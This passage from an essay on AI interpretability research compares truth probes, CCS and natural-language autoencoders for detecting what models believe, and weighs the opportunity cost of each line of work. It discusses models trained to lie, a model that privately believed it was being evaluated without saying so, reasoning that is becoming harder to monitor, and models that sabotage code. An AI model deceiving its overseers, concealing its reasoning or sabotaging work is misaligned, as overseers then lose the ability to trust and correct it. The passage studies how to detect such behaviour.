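The probes trained on bare statements detected lies much more often than misleading answers. Training on dialogue narrowed the gap, perhaps because an evasive answer is easier to detect when the question is visible. Mistral's dialogue probe flagged misleading answers more often than false ones, which suggests it was not detecting falsehood. It was also only 61 per cent accurate on ordinary true and false statements.

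These tests are modest, since the models chose from ready-made answers and were instructed to do so, but the conceptual point does not depend on them. A truth probe that classifies a true statement about African predators as true is working correctly, and a CCS probe that tracked truth perfectly would classify it the same way.

The original plan for latent knowledge suffers less from this problem because it does not rely on checking what a model writes. A researcher could run the probe directly on the claim "Bronston has had a Swiss bank account". That works only if someone thinks to test that claim and the probe accurately detects the model's knowledge.

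### Turning activations into text

The detector that worked best on lies that models were trained to tell depends on readable reasoning, which developers expect to become less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is partly why Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has shifted its focus from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months.

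Lindsey argues that concern about unwritten reasoning also makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Translating activations into ordinary language is one way to make them readable.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool of this kind. Its two parts both start as copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The researchers checked these findings with other methods, such as varying the prompt.

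No person labels any activation in this process either. If the first part wrote "true" wherever it should write "false" and vice versa, and the second part learned to read the words that way, the rebuilt activations would be just as accurate. CCS has the same ambiguity about which of its two groups is the true one. Both parts start as copies of a model that already uses the words normally, which makes a complete reversal unlikely, but the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge.

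Text does have one clear advantage over a single-output probe such as CCS, which returns a number whichever feature it has found. If the most prominent thing in an activation were a stray "Banana" or a professor's opinion, a text description might mention it, and a researcher who had never thought of that distractor could notice it.

### The argument from opportunity cost

The most practical reason to drop a method is that people could spend their time on something better. CCS attracted a lot of attention, and one reader of the DeepMind critique knew of dozens of people who had wanted to start research in this direction. A commenter on Chan's review thought that many people had greatly overrated the experimental results because they misunderstood what the method did and why it worked.

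The DeepMind researchers applied this reasoning to their own work. They had hoped to study how coherent beliefs develop as training turns a model into an agent. When a reader objected that Chinchilla was a poor choice for studying a model's own beliefs, one of them agreed that the lack of agent-like models was a significant limitation. Repeating the work on newer Gemini models would have answered the objection, but after their first results, they thought their time was better spent on other work.

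Other teams have since made similar choices on a larger scale. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well. The team now chooses problems where it has a comparative advantage. Cooney and colleagues similarly question whether work that benefits only their own field, lie detection, is the best use of the next researcher's time, because better examples of misbehaving models would help many kinds of auditing.

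Defenders can reply that the case for abandonment needs a better alternative, and that the main alternatives also lack ground truth about a model's beliefs. Labelled truth probes have no labels for what a model knows and people do not. Lie detectors have few lies that anyone can verify, and methods that describe activations have no known correct descriptions to check against. If every method has this problem, the faults of CCS are not evidence in favour of the others. The DeepMind estimate for the wider family also leaves a 30 per cent chance that some such method would help directly, which could justify continued work on an important problem with no established solution.

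The reply is correct but incomplete, because the problem is worse for some routes than for others. Labels usually help where people can check the answers, as they did in the experiment with Alice and Bob. Some safety work also doesn't require ground truth about a model's beliefs. For example, an auditor can establish that a model sabotages code without determining what the model believed it was doing.

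The routes also differ in how easily researchers can detect their errors. If researchers read in a description of an activation that the model suspects it is being tested, they can remove the clues that would arouse suspicion and see whether its behaviour changes. A low CCS loss gives them no similar prediction to test, because a probe can have the same low loss whether it has found the right feature or the wrong one.
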